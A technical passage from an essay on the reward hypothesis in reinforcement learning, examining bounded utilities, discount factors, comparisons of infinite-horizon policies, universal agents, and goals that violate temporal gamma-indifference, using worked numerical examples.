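The formula can also be far too generous, because the largest reward and the largest discount may belong to different transitions. If we add the crash with reward −1,000 and discount 0 to work and sleep, it gives a bound of 10,000. A tighter bound comes from considering each transition separately. Suppose all discounts are below 1, and let M be the largest value of r(t)/(1 − γ(t)), or 0 if all these values are negative. If u(h) is at most M, then

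u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) ≤ (1 − γ(t))M + γ(t)M = M.

The empty history has utility 0, which is at most M, so adding transitions never raises the utility above M. The same argument gives a lower bound. With the crash included, utilities range from −1,000 to just under 20. Since r(t)/(1 − γ(t)) is the value of repeating t forever, no history can be better than repeating the best single transition forever or, if every transition has negative reward, than the empty history.

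If there are infinitely many transitions, the total can be unbounded even when the reward is bounded and every discount is below 1. Suppose there is a transition for every positive whole number n, with reward 1 and discount 1 − 1/n. Repeating the nth transition forever gives a total of n, so no single bound holds for all the totals.

The test also requires that any transition can follow any other. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that if an agent cares only about the states in which it starts and ends, its utility is the change in a potential, which is a number attached to each state. For example, suppose a lift in a five-storey building earns 1 for each floor it climbs and loses 1 for each floor it descends, with a discount of 1. Its total is always its current floor minus its starting floor, so the total never exceeds 4. But if histories can contain arbitrary sequences of transitions, the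 lift can climb from the first floor to the third any number of times in a row without coming down. Each climb adds 2, so the total is unbounded, as the test implies.

### What a bounded total means for choices

A bounded total affects how a person treats small chances of very good outcomes. An hour of work is worth 2, and every history of work and sleep is worth less than 20. A 10% chance of any history, with nothing otherwise, is therefore worth less than 2, so she will choose one certain hour of work over the gamble.

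Someone who earns 1 for each hour of work, with a discount of 1, has no such limit. She prefers a one-in-a-million chance of working for two million hours to one certain hour, because the gamble's expected total is 2. For any certain outcome and any positive probability, some number of hours makes the gamble better. The five axioms allow both kinds of preference, and Bowling and colleagues explicitly include a discount of 1 with an unbounded sum of rewards.

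### Multipliers above 1

If we drop the requirement that discounts be at most 1, a bounded total brings it back, provided that the person isn't indifferent between all histories. Take two histories A and B with different utilities and put the same transition t in front of both, n times. Each repetition multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t), so after n repetitions the difference is

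γ(t)ⁿ[u(A) − u(B)].

If γ(t) exceeds 1, this grows without limit, so the utilities can't all lie within fixed bounds. The violinist, for whom tuning has reward −1 and multiplier 1.5, provides an example:

| Times she tunes first | Concerto | Finger exercise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 20 | −0.25 | 20.25 |
| 3 | 29 | −1.375 | 30.375 |

After ten tunings the concerto is worth about 463. Memorylessness allows these preferences, but memorylessness together with a bounded utility does not.

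The economists Meyer and Epstein used a similar argument to show that discounts can't exceed 1 if utilities are bounded. In Pitis's summary, they also assume that every endless course of events has a utility and that at least one of these utilities is not zero. A step with a multiplier above 1 must then have a reward of 0, because otherwise the sum for repeating it forever would not exist. Repeatedly putting that step before a course of events with nonzero utility makes the utility grow without limit, which contradicts the assumption that utilities are bounded. The comparison of two histories above doesn't require showing that the reward is 0.

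Pitis rejects the argument for two reasons. Preferences in that framework are over prospects, which pair a state with a policy, so a single course of events may not have a utility. Even if all plausible courses of events had bounded utilities, repeating one step forever might not be plausible. Pitis's example is a chess program, which has no reason to evaluate a game in which White plays the same opening pawn move over and over.

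This second reply is convincing for an agent in a known environment, but it doesn't work in Bowling and colleagues' framework, where histories include every finite sequence of transitions, possible or not. A designer who wants a bounded utility in that framework therefore has to accept discounts of at most 1.

In Pitis's framework, expected utility can be finite even when the possible totals are unbounded. In the cliff example with slipping, an agent that tries to stay on the high path gets a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 1.2, and succeeds half of the time. After 20 successes in a row, its discounted total is about 4,700, and the total would keep growing with further successes. But the chance of 20 successes in a row is only about one in a million. The effective factor is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, so the rewards for trying contribute only 25/(1 − 0.6) = 62.5 to the expectation. Pitis proves a general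 version of this for finitely many states, under a technical condition. For any policy that depends only on the current state, the expected product of the multipliers over n steps tends to zero as n grows, even if some of them exceed 1.

### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

The lotteries in the Markov Reward Theorem give positive probability to only finitely many histories. Without this restriction, a lottery can have infinite expected utility if the total reward is unbounded. Suppose every step has reward 1 and discount 1, so a history of length n has utility n. Let L be a lottery that gives a history of length n with probability c/n², where c ≈ 0.608 makes the probabilities add up to 1. Length n then contributes n × c/n² = c/n to the expected utility of L, and the sum of c/n over all n is infinite.

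Ranking lotteries by expected utility then violates two of the axioms. Continuity requires that, for some probability p, a mixture giving L with probability p and the empty history otherwise is as good as one certain step, which is worth 1. But the mixture is worth 0 if p is 0 and infinity if p is positive. Independence requires L to be better than a fair coin toss between L and the empty history, but both have infinite expected utility and so rank equally.

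A similar problem led to expected utility theory. In the St. Petersburg game, which Nicholas Bernoulli described in the eighteenth century, a casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. It pays $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected payment, which is therefore infinite, though few people would pay much to play. Bowling and colleagues recount that Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli independently proposed that people maximise expected utility instead of expected money. If utility grows slowly enough with money, the game has a modest value. But if utility has no upper limit, the casino can make the game's expected utility infinite by choosing a prize with utility at least 2ⁿ for heads on the nth toss.

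Suppose we assign this new game a finite utility U without using the formula. The four axioms, applied to the larger set of lotteries, still imply that if we split a lottery into finitely many parts, its utility is the probability-weighted average of theirs. Suppose we also accept that a lottery is at least as good as the empty history if all its outcomes are. Then the first N prizes contribute at least N to U, and the rest contribute at least 0. So U is at least N for every N, which is impossible for a finite number. If the axioms and this further principle are to cover lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, utility must therefore be bounded above. The same argument with very bad outcomes shows that it must also be bounded below. If utility is bounded on both sides, every such lottery has a finite expected utility between the bounds.

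The policies of Bowling and colleagues avoid this problem because there are finitely many transitions. With six transitions, a policy can produce at most 6ⁿ histories after n steps, so its lottery has finitely many outcomes. With reward 1 and discount 1, the policy's value after n steps is n. The lottery L never arises, because the rule for policies compares lotteries over histories of equal length and L mixes all lengths.

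With infinitely many observations, the problem can appear at the first step. If the screen shows n with probability proportional to 1/n², and seeing n has reward n, the expected first reward is infinite for every policy. So although the Markov Reward Theorem still holds for infinitely many transitions, going from lotteries to policies requires a further assumption. A bounded reward would keep the sums finite, because with discounts of at most 1 the total after t steps can't exceed t times the bound.

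### Universal agents

A universal agent is a theoretical agent that gives some probability to each environment in a very large class, such as all those a computer program could simulate, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. It faces lotteries with infinitely many outcomes even if it has only two possible observations, because there are infinitely many environments and it evaluates an infinite future in each.

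*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that this agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies if its utility is unbounded, because every policy's expected utility is then either infinite or undefined. The theorem assumes that every computable environment has positive probability and that a program can compute a positive lower bound on each of these probabilities. It also assumes that utility depends on the sequence of observations and is "computably unbounded" above, which means roughly that, for any level of utility, a program can find a finite initial sequence of observations that guarantees at least that much.

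The proof relies on the fact that short programs can specify enormous numbers. The largest number that any of the first n programs on a list produces will exceed any given computable function of n for infinitely many n, including the reciprocals of the lower limits on the probabilities. For each of these largest numbers, De Blanc constructs an environment that shows a fixed sequence of observations with at least that much utility. For infinitely many of these environments, probability times utility is at least 1, so their contributions can't add up to a finite number. Since the sequences don't depend on the agent's actions, this is true for every policy.

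For example, suppose the observations are zeros and ones, and utility is the number of ones before the first zero, or 0 if no zero ever appears. Every sequence has a finite utility, but every policy has infinite expected utility, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another. De Blanc considers a different premise perhaps the most questionable, namely that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about her perception of her family but not about her family.

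Theories of universal agents can avoid the problem by assuming bounded rewards and a discount. A recent example is Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, who take finite sets of actions, observations and rewards, with every reward between 0 and 1. They define the return as

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

for a constant γ between 0 and 1, so that the return also lies between 0 and 1. In this setting they define AIXI, the best-known universal agent, as the policy with the highest expected return when the agent averages over a countable class of environments, each with positive probability. Every policy then has a finite value in every environment and in the average.

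The bound also lets the agent ignore the distant future. If γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps can change the return by less than 0.01, because 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. Kim and Lee's agent predicts returns over a fixed number of steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M for some whole number M. Because the return stays between 0 and 1, the rounding leaves finitely many values to predict. Their framework treats the reward as part of what the agent receives from the environment, and it assumes the reward's range rather than deriving it from axioms about preferences.

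### Can every reward lie between 0 and 1?

In their 2023 conference slides, Bowling and colleagues also give the reward as a number from 0 to 1, while the paper allows any real number. With finitely many transitions, it may seem that we can always convert one into the other by rescaling.

Dividing every reward by r_max puts them all between −1 and 1 and changes only the unit of utility, as does the factor 1 − γ in Kim and Lee's return. But negative rewards stay negative, and removing them requires a shift. Since r(t) is the utility of t alone and the empty history has utility 0, a reward from 0 to 1 implies that no transition is worse than nothing happening and, by the formula for the total, that no history is either. The slides' version of the Markov Reward Theorem would therefore need a further axiom to exclude goals such as avoiding a crash.

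Adding the same number to every reward preserves the ranking of policies if all transitions share one discount, but can reverse it if they don't. For example, subtracting 3 from the rewards for work and sleep changes them from 2 and 1 to −1 and −2. Work followed by sleep is then worth −2.8 and sleep followed by work −2.5, so the second order becomes better. If a person's true rewards are −1 and −2, adding 3 to make them positive would therefore reverse the person's preference between the two orders.

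Such a shift can change which behavior is best. Suppose a robot gets −1 for each step inside a maze, with a discount of 1, and reaching the exit has reward 0 and discount 0. The robot does best to leave quickly. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, each step inside earns 1 and the exit earns 2, so the robot earns more in total the longer it stays.

There is a safer shift, which adds a different amount to each transition. For some constant c, replace r(t) with

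r(t) + c(1 − γ(t)).

Let Pₙ be the product of the discounts of the first n transitions, with P₀ = 1. The addition to the reward at step n has weight Pₙ₋₁, so it contributes

Pₙ₋₁ × c(1 − γ(tₙ)) = c(Pₙ₋₁ − Pₙ).

When we add these contributions over n steps, the intermediate products cancel, and the total rises by c(1 − Pₙ). If Pₙ tends to zero in an endless history, the total rises by c, whatever the history contains. The shift therefore doesn't change how the totals of such histories are ordered.

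Suppose work has a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.9, and sleep has a reward of −2 and a discount of 0.5. Choosing c = 10 adds 1 to the reward for work and 5 to the reward for sleep. The table compares this with adding 3 to both rewards.

| | True rewards | Add 3 | Add 10(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for work | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward for sleep | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Work forever | −10 | 20 | 0 |
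| Sleep forever | −4 | 2 | 6 |
| Work, then sleep | −2.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Sleep, then work | −2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Work twice | −1.9 | 3.8 | 0 |

Adding 3 ranks endless work above endless sleep, when it should rank below. The safer shift raises both endless totals by 10, and dividing by 3 then gives rewards of 0 and 1, within the range on the slides. But this shift changes the ranking of finite histories. Working twice was the best way to spend two hours and is now the worst of those in the table, because its product of discounts is 0.81, compared with 0.45 for each mixed order.

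Even for endless behaviour, the shift can break ties under Bowling and colleagues' rule. Suppose reading and walking both have reward 0, with discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, and some other transition matters to the person. Before the shift, reading forever and walking forever are equally good after any number of steps. After a shift with c = 10, reading for n steps is worth 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) and walking for n steps is worth 10(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Both values approach 10, but walking is ahead at every step, so it is better under the rule.

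If the product of discounts doesn't tend to zero, the shift can fail more seriously. Suppose a chess player gets a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, each with discount 0, while all other moves have reward 0 and discount 1. With c = 1, the rewards for a win, draw and loss become 2, 1 and 0, and the other moves still have reward 0. If the rules allowed a game to go on forever, the shift would change it from being as good as a draw to being as bad as a loss.

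### Bounded utilities that need unbounded rewards

In the Markov Reward Theorem, a bounded utility gives a bounded reward because the discount comes from the preferences. If the discount is chosen in advance instead, a bounded utility can give an unbounded reward. *Utility versus Reward function* (Armstrong, 2018) compares a reward that may depend on the whole history with a utility over complete worlds, each of which includes everything the agent ever does and observes. When the agent knows that it will act for a fixed number of steps, any reward can be replaced by a utility that leads to the same choices, and vice versa.

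For endless behaviour, a bounded reward with a discount always has an equivalent bounded utility, which is its discounted total. To convert a utility into a reward, Armstrong chooses a reference policy and calculates the utility the agent would expect if it followed that policy from now on. The reward for each step is the change it makes to this expected utility, divided by the step's discount weight. This works if the possible effect of later behaviour on utility shrinks to zero as the history grows, but the resulting reward need not be bounded.

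Suppose an agent can choose a or b at each step. Number the steps from 0, and let choosing a at step n add 0.9ⁿ to its utility, while choosing b adds nothing. The utility never exceeds 10. If the reference policy is always to choose b, then choosing a at step n raises expected utility by 0.9ⁿ. With an imposed discount of 0.5, a reward at step n has weight 0.5ⁿ, so the reward for choosing a must be

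0.9ⁿ/0.5ⁿ = 1.8ⁿ.

This is about 357 at step 10 and over 127,000 at step 20. The rewards have to grow because the imposed discount reduces the weight of later steps faster than the agent's own preferences do.

This goal nevertheless satisfies all five axioms, with a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b, and a discount of 0.9 for both. The reward was unbounded only because we used the wrong discount, and it is bounded if we take the discount from the preferences.

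Armstrong also considers weights that have a finite sum but eventually exceed γⁿ for every γ below 1. Weights of 1/n², with steps numbered from 1, are an example. The utility is still bounded, but the reward for choosing a at step n is 1/n² divided by γⁿ, which grows without limit for every constant discount below 1. Here we can't derive a better discount from the preferences, because these weights shrink by a different fraction at each step and so violate temporal γ-indifference, as hyperbolic weights do. Without a discount, a reward of 1/n² for choosing a at step n would be bounded and would sum to the utility, but the agent would have to know the step number.

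The equivalences hold only for agents that calculate expected values exactly. In practice, Armstrong thinks a utility is most useful when the designer knows which final outcomes are ideal, and a reward is most useful when she knows which next moves are best. The construction also requires later behaviour to matter less and less, which excludes goals that depend on what the agent does at every step forever.

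## How are policies that run forever compared?

Under Assumption 2 of Bowling and colleagues, one policy that runs forever is at least as good as another if its n-step lottery is at least as good for every n from some N on. If the goal has a Markov reward, this means comparing Vₙ, the expected discounted total of the first n rewards.

N can differ for each pair of policies and can be very large. One policy is strictly better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse is false. This means that it never falls behind after some point and is strictly ahead at infinitely many lengths.

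### Discounted, episodic and average reward

With finitely many transitions and a constant discount below 1, Vₙ approaches the ordinary discounted sum, and the policy with the higher sum eventually stays ahead. Suppose γ = 0.9. One policy earns 1 at each of the first five steps and nothing afterwards, and another earns nothing for the first five steps and 1 at every step after that. Their discounted sums are about 4.1 and 5.9. The second policy is behind for 16 steps and ahead from the 17th on, so it is better.

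Suppose an episodic task gives reward 1 and discount 0 for reaching an exit, and reward 0 and discount 1 for everything else. Vₙ is then the probability of reaching the exit within n steps, and a policy that is more likely to reach it eventually is better.

With every discount set to 1, a policy's average reward is the limit of Vₙ/n, if it exists. By Proposition C.1 in Bowling and colleagues' appendix, the policy with the higher average eventually has the higher total, because the difference between the totals, divided by n, approaches the positive difference between the averages. For example, one machine might cost 100 at the first step and then earn 1.1 per step, while another earns 1 per step from the start. The first machine's total is lower through step 1,010, equal at step 1,011 and higher after that.

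If the averages are equal, the policies may still differ in bias, which is the limit of the expected total after we subtract the average from every reward. The rewards 5, 1, 1, 1 and so on have average 1 and bias 4, while an unbroken run of 1s has average 1 and bias 0. According to Proposition C.2, the policy with the higher bias eventually has the higher total. Here it is ahead by 4 at every step. (The printed proof contains a stray factor of 1/n, which doesn't affect the result.)

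With a discount of 1, Assumption 2 therefore never contradicts a strict ranking by average reward, but it breaks many ties. Someone who cared only about the long-run average would be indifferent between the two runs of rewards above, while Assumption 2 ranks one above the other. Few people are likely to want a rule that keeps such ties. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, describes the standard criticism that average reward ignores improvements in any finite number of periods.

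### Strict preferences between equal sums

The rule also breaks ties between discounted sums. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose one policy earns 1 on the first step and then nothing, while another earns 0.5 at every step. Both infinite discounted sums are 1. But after n steps the first policy has a discounted total of 1 and the second has 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so the first is ahead after every step and is strictly better, although its lead is less than one millionth after 20 steps.

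In the exit example, one policy may reach the exit with probability 1/2 at each step and another with probability 1/3. Both eventually reach it with probability 1, but after any number of steps the first is more likely to have arrived. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (2019) studies such comparisons and shows that they strictly refine the usual standard, which considers only the probability of ever arriving. The refinement is attractive for arrival times because it favours the quicker policy.

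It is harder to defend for the two discounted sums, because someone who values endless streams by their discounted sum has no reason to prefer either. A close relative of Assumption 2, which economists call the overtaking criterion, avoids the problem. Jonsson traces it to work by Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1965. In Jonsson's version, a policy is at least as good as another if the lower limit of its lead is at least zero. A policy that trails by an amount that shrinks to zero passes this test, so the two discounted policies tie.

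### Policies that cannot be compared

Even a goal that satisfies completeness can leave two policies unranked. With a discount of 1, compare the rewards 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on with the rewards 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and so on:

| Total after | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, … | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first policy is ahead after every odd number of steps and behind after every even number. Neither policy is at least as good as the other, so the rule leaves them unranked rather than tied. The reward still matches the goal in the sense of Assumption 4, because the goal leaves the same pair unranked.

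This can leave an agent without a best policy even if it has only one decision to make. In an example that Jonsson adapts from Denardo and Miller, the agent can take 2 now and then receive 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, or take c now and then receive 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. The first option's total reward is higher by 2 − c after an odd number of steps and lower by c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, neither option is at least as good as the other. If the agent only needs a policy that no other policy strictly beats, both options qualify.

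Average reward has the opposite weakness. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) restates a textbook theorem that some policy is optimal for average reward if there are finitely many states and actions and the process is "unichain", meaning roughly that any fixed way of acting eventually leads to a single set of recurring states. Jonsson's example meets these conditions, but both options have an average of 1, so average reward ranks taking 2 now the same as taking 1.99 or a million.

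In 1966, Arthur Veinott proposed a compromise called average overtaking, which averages the lead over time. If c = 1.5, the first option's lead alternates between 0.5 and −1.5, averaging −0.5, so the second option is better. In the table, the lead alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, so the policies tie. This criterion fits easily into the framework of Bowling and colleagues, because the average lead over n steps is the difference in expected utility between two lotteries. Each lottery picks a length from 1 to n at random, then picks a history of that length.

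Jonsson also gives a reason to favour this compromise. If a criterion satisfies five conditions, then any policy it ranks best among stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, is also best by average overtaking. Two of the conditions are that raising any single reward makes a stream better, and that swapping the rewards of two steps makes no difference. However, Jonsson cites a proof by Luc Lauwers that no explicitly definable ranking can satisfy these two conditions and compare every pair of endless streams of zeros and ones. So with a discount of 1, treating all steps alike leaves some policies incomparable.

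### Are the five axioms necessary?

Bowling and colleagues conclude that, under their four assumptions, the reward hypothesis holds "if and only if Axioms 1-5 are satisfied". The "if" is correct, but their definitions imply that the "only if" conflicts with Assumption 2. The bonus for histories exactly two transitions long is one of many counterexamples.

Take a goal with utility u and a Markov reward, and add any function f of a history's length:

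v(h) = u(h) + f(length of h).

The change adds f(n) to every policy's expected utility after n steps, so the ranking of policies stays the same in every environment. The four expected-utility axioms still hold, because v is a utility, but temporal γ-indifference generally fails.

For example, let f(n) = n². With a reward of 2 and a discount of 0.9, one, two and three hours of work have utilities 2, 3.8 and 5.42. Adding n² gives 3, 7.8 and 14.42. The axiom now requires a discount for work of (7.8 − 3)/3 = 1.6 when comparing one hour of work with nothing, and (14.42 − 3)/7.8, or about 1.46, when comparing two hours with nothing. No single discount satisfies both comparisons, and both values are above the limit of 1. Yet the original rewards for work and sleep still rank every pair of policies as v does.

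Some functions of length do preserve the axiom. Suppose that f(0) = 0 and that the person is not indifferent between all histories of equal length. Then the discounts can't change, and for each transition t the quantity

f(n + 1) − γ(t)f(n)

must be the same for every n. If all transitions share one discount γ, the solutions are f(n) = c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) for some number c, which is what we get by adding c to every reward. If two transitions have different discounts, only f = 0 works.

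Average reward also falls into this gap, so the gap isn't limited to artificial goals. Suppose a person ranks finite histories by their average reward per step, with the empty history's average set to 0. Let one transition have reward 1 and another reward 0. The second transition on its own is exactly as good as nothing, but adding it after the first lowers the average from 1 to 0.5. No discount can reproduce this drop, because a transition worth 0 on its own still adds 0 after discounting. But two histories of the same length have the same order by average as by total, so the same rewards with a discount of 1 rank all policies correctly.

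The other axioms are not necessary either. A person may refuse to compare histories of different lengths, which violates completeness, without changing her ranking of policies. Her preferences over histories shorter than 1,000 steps could even be cyclic, because Assumption 2 lets us start comparing at step 1,000. None of this affects the Markov Reward Theorem, which is about lotteries.

*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) avoids comparisons between lengths by ranking only lotteries over histories of one fixed length. There too, the four expected-utility axioms guarantee only a reward that may depend on the whole history. To get a Markov reward without the superfluous requirements, we would need axioms that relate longer histories to shorter ones but compare only histories of equal length. Bowling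 and colleagues do not provide such axioms.

### Goals about the whole of an endless history

We can give endless behaviour a utility directly instead of judging it by its finite beginnings. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* does this, and connects endless behaviour to its finite beginnings through horizon continuity, the axiom that a switch to another policy hardly matters if it comes late enough. Pitis describes it as a mild form of impatience, similar to an axiom that Matthew Sobel proposed in 1975. Bowling and colleagues mention both axioms as alternatives to their own rule.

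The axiom excludes some goals that Assumption 2 allows. Suppose an agent can press a button once, at any time, for a reward of 1, and there is no penalty for waiting. Waiting n steps and then pressing is worth 1 for every n, but waiting forever is worth 0, so horizon continuity fails. Under Assumption 2, all policies that press at some fixed time are equally good, and never pressing is worse.

Pitis needs horizon continuity to show that if there is an optimal policy, there is also a stationary one. The proof takes the first step of an optimal policy and repeats it n times before continuing with the original policy. The result is as good as the original policy for every n, and horizon continuity extends this to repeating the step forever. Without the axiom, this extension can fail. In the button example, waiting is the first step of an optimal policy, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

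*Utility versus Reward function* gives an example in which utility depends on the whole infinite history. An agent can choose a or b at each step, and its utility is 1 if it chooses a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b. No finite run of a's guarantees a utility of 1, because the agent could still choose b later. Armstrong's method, which rewards changes in expected utility under a reference policy, fails here if that policy is always to choose b. The expected utility is then 0 after every history, so every reward is 0, and the agent has no reason to choose a, even though doing so forever would give it a utility of 1.

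A different reward ranks policies as the utility does, except in some ties. Let b have reward −1 and discount 0, and let a have reward 0 and discount 1. A policy's value after n steps is then minus the probability that it has chosen b by then, so a policy that is more likely than another never to choose b eventually has the higher value. An exception is that this reward ranks choosing b with probability 1/3 at each step above choosing it with probability 1/2, although both policies will eventually choose b and so have the same utility. The example is therefore a problem for Armstrong's choice of reference policy more than for rewards.

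The goal of choosing a infinitely often is harder, because no finite history can achieve it or rule it out. No transitive preference over finite histories can produce this goal through Assumption 2. Suppose one did. Always choosing a is strictly better than always choosing b, so a run of a's must be better than an equally long run of b's at infinitely many lengths. Suppose an agent chooses b until it reaches such a length, chooses a once, and then returns to b. If it never chose a again, it would fail the goal, as an agent that always chooses b does, so from some length on its history must be exactly as good as a run of b's. The agent waits until this is true at a length where a run of a's is better, and then chooses a once more. If it repeats this forever, it chooses a infinitely often, so its history should eventually be exactly as good as a run of a's. But its history is worse than a run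 of a's at each of the infinitely many lengths where it stops waiting, which is a contradiction.

One can also start with endless histories and derive a ranking of finite ones. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), a person prefers one unfinished history to another exactly when she prefers the first one's lottery of endless continuations to the second's. Suppose one history has earned 3 and the agent can expect 10 more, while another has earned 5 and the agent can expect only 2 more. Without discounting, the first is better under this ranking, 13 to 7. In Bowling and colleagues' framework the second is better, because the utility of a finite history covers only what has already happened. The 2024 ranking therefore depends on what the person believes will happen next as well as on her goal.

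### Histories that may stop

So far, every policy has run forever. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) considers a universal agent that can't assume this. Its hypotheses are programs that predict what it will observe, and some of them stop making predictions after finitely many steps. No algorithm can identify in advance all the programs that will stop. For example, a hypothesis might assign probability 0.5 to one symbol as the next observation and 0.4 to the other, leaving 0.1 unassigned.

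On one interpretation, the missing 0.1 is the probability that the agent's history ends there, an event researchers often call death. The agent then needs utilities for finite histories as well as endless ones. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret the 0.1 as ignorance about what comes next. On that interpretation, they calculate expected utility with a Choquet integral, which here assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

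Whether missing probability is interpreted as death or ignorance can change which policy is better. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the history first. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ, so always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better policy, because even the worst continuation gives 1 per step, the lowest reward in the example.

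When the possible rewards are non-negative and include 0, the two interpretations give the same value, because the worst continuation gives zero reward from then on. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They also concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

Their agent can have any continuous utility, meaning that the best and worst continuations of a history become nearly equal in utility as the history grows longer. They prove that an optimal policy then exists, but without continuity there may be none. For example, an agent might get an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t for pressing a button for the first time at step t. Waiting one more step always earns more (0.9 at step 10, about 0.91 at step 11), but waiting forever earns nothing. Continuity is not necessary for an optimal policy, however.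 A utility of 1 for choosing a forever and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because a single b can always reduce it from 1 to 0, but always choosing a is optimal.

Once histories can end, comparisons between histories of different lengths also matter. Suppose we subtract 3 from both rewards in the example with two actions, so that action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1. This wouldn't change the ranking of policies if histories never ended. But if missing probability means death, always choosing action 1 is worth −2 and always choosing action 2 is worth −1/3. Action 2 is now better, partly because it is likely to end the history early, which avoids further losses. Adding n² to the utility can also change the ranking, because the two policies no longer produce histories of the same length.

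## Which goals violate temporal γ-indifference, and can richer observations repair them?

The goal of pressing a key exactly once satisfies the four expected-utility axioms but violates temporal γ-indifference, because after one press, another press makes things worse instead of better. Other goals also violate it because what has already happened changes which of two futures is better.

### Different actions in two states

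Abel and colleagues describe such a goal, which they call the entailment case. An agent chooses action a₁ or a₂ in a left state, and again in a right state. Its designer wants the two actions to differ but doesn't mind which one it takes in which state. Suppose the agent visits the left state first, and a history has utility 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they are the same.

This goal ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it satisfies the first four axioms. To test the fifth, let A be taking a₁ in the right state and B taking a₂ there. Let t₁ and t₂ be taking a₁ and a₂ in the left state. Putting each of these in front of A and B gives

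u(t₁·B) − u(t₁·A) = γ(t₁)[u(B) − u(A)]

u(t₂·B) − u(t₂·A) = γ(t₂)[u(B) − u(A)].

The left side is 1 in the first line and −1 in the second. Discounts can't be negative, so the first line requires B to be better than A, and the second requires A to be better than B. Bowling and colleagues also conclude that the goal violates the fifth axiom, but they consider only one action in the left state. That isn't enough for a contradiction, because the designer could prefer B to A.

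The failure doesn't come from the axiom's unnecessary comparisons between histories of different lengths, since all four histories have length two. No Markov reward can rank the corresponding policies correctly either, because B would have to be worth more than A after a₁ and less after a₂. Abel and colleagues reach this result by considering optimal policies. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so taking the same action twice is optimal too.

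Relaxing a task slightly can make it expressible. Suppose the designer wants to rule out taking a₂ in both states. If the three other policies must be equally good, no Markov reward works, because the forbidden policy would tie with them. But if they only have to beat the forbidden policy, a reward of 0 for a₁ and −1 for a₂ is enough. With a discount of 1, the forbidden policy gets −2 and the others get 0 or −1.

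Failures of this kind are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, more often when the policies in a set differed more from one another. A simple example is always moving in the same direction on a grid. The first move can be in any direction, but every later move must match it.

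### Policies that differ only where the agent never goes

In Bowling and colleagues' "steady state" case, the agent never reaches the right state. The designer accepts a policy that would take a₂ on the left and a₁ on the right, but rejects one that would take a₂ in both. The two policies produce the same histories with the same probabilities. Bowling and colleagues point out that the designer's preference therefore violates Assumption 2 rather than the fifth axiom, like the preference between the two guards whom no one will ever offer a bribe.

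Memory cannot help here, because a record of the past would be the same under both policies. The designer would have to inspect the agent's program and treat what she finds as one of her observations.

### Two objectives with different discounts

A person can also violate the fifth axiom by combining two goals that each satisfy it. Suppose she adds up two objectives, one with a discount of 0.9 and the other with a discount of 0.5. One continuation is worth 2 under the first objective and 0 under the second, and another is worth 0 and 3. We then put an empty step, with no reward under either objective, in front of both:

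| | Worth (2, 0) | Worth (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 2 | 3 |
| After one empty step | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |

The first continuation was worse by 1 and is now better by 0.3, so the discount for the empty step would have to be −0.3. The four expected-utility axioms still hold, because the sum of two expected utilities is an expected utility.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) uses such a sum to model procrastination. Each day an agent can work or play. Playing earns 0.5 under an objective with a discount of 0.5, and working earns 0.3 under an objective with a discount of 0.9.

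| Plan | Total |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But if the agent recalculates every morning, it reaches the same conclusion each time and never works, which is the worst of the four plans. To carry out the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played.

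Pitis proves that the problem isn't specific to adding objectives together. Suppose that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and that none of them depends on the past. Suppose also that the combined preference is indifferent whenever every objective is, that each objective can affect it, and that the method of combination works for any objectives. These requirements contradict each other if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

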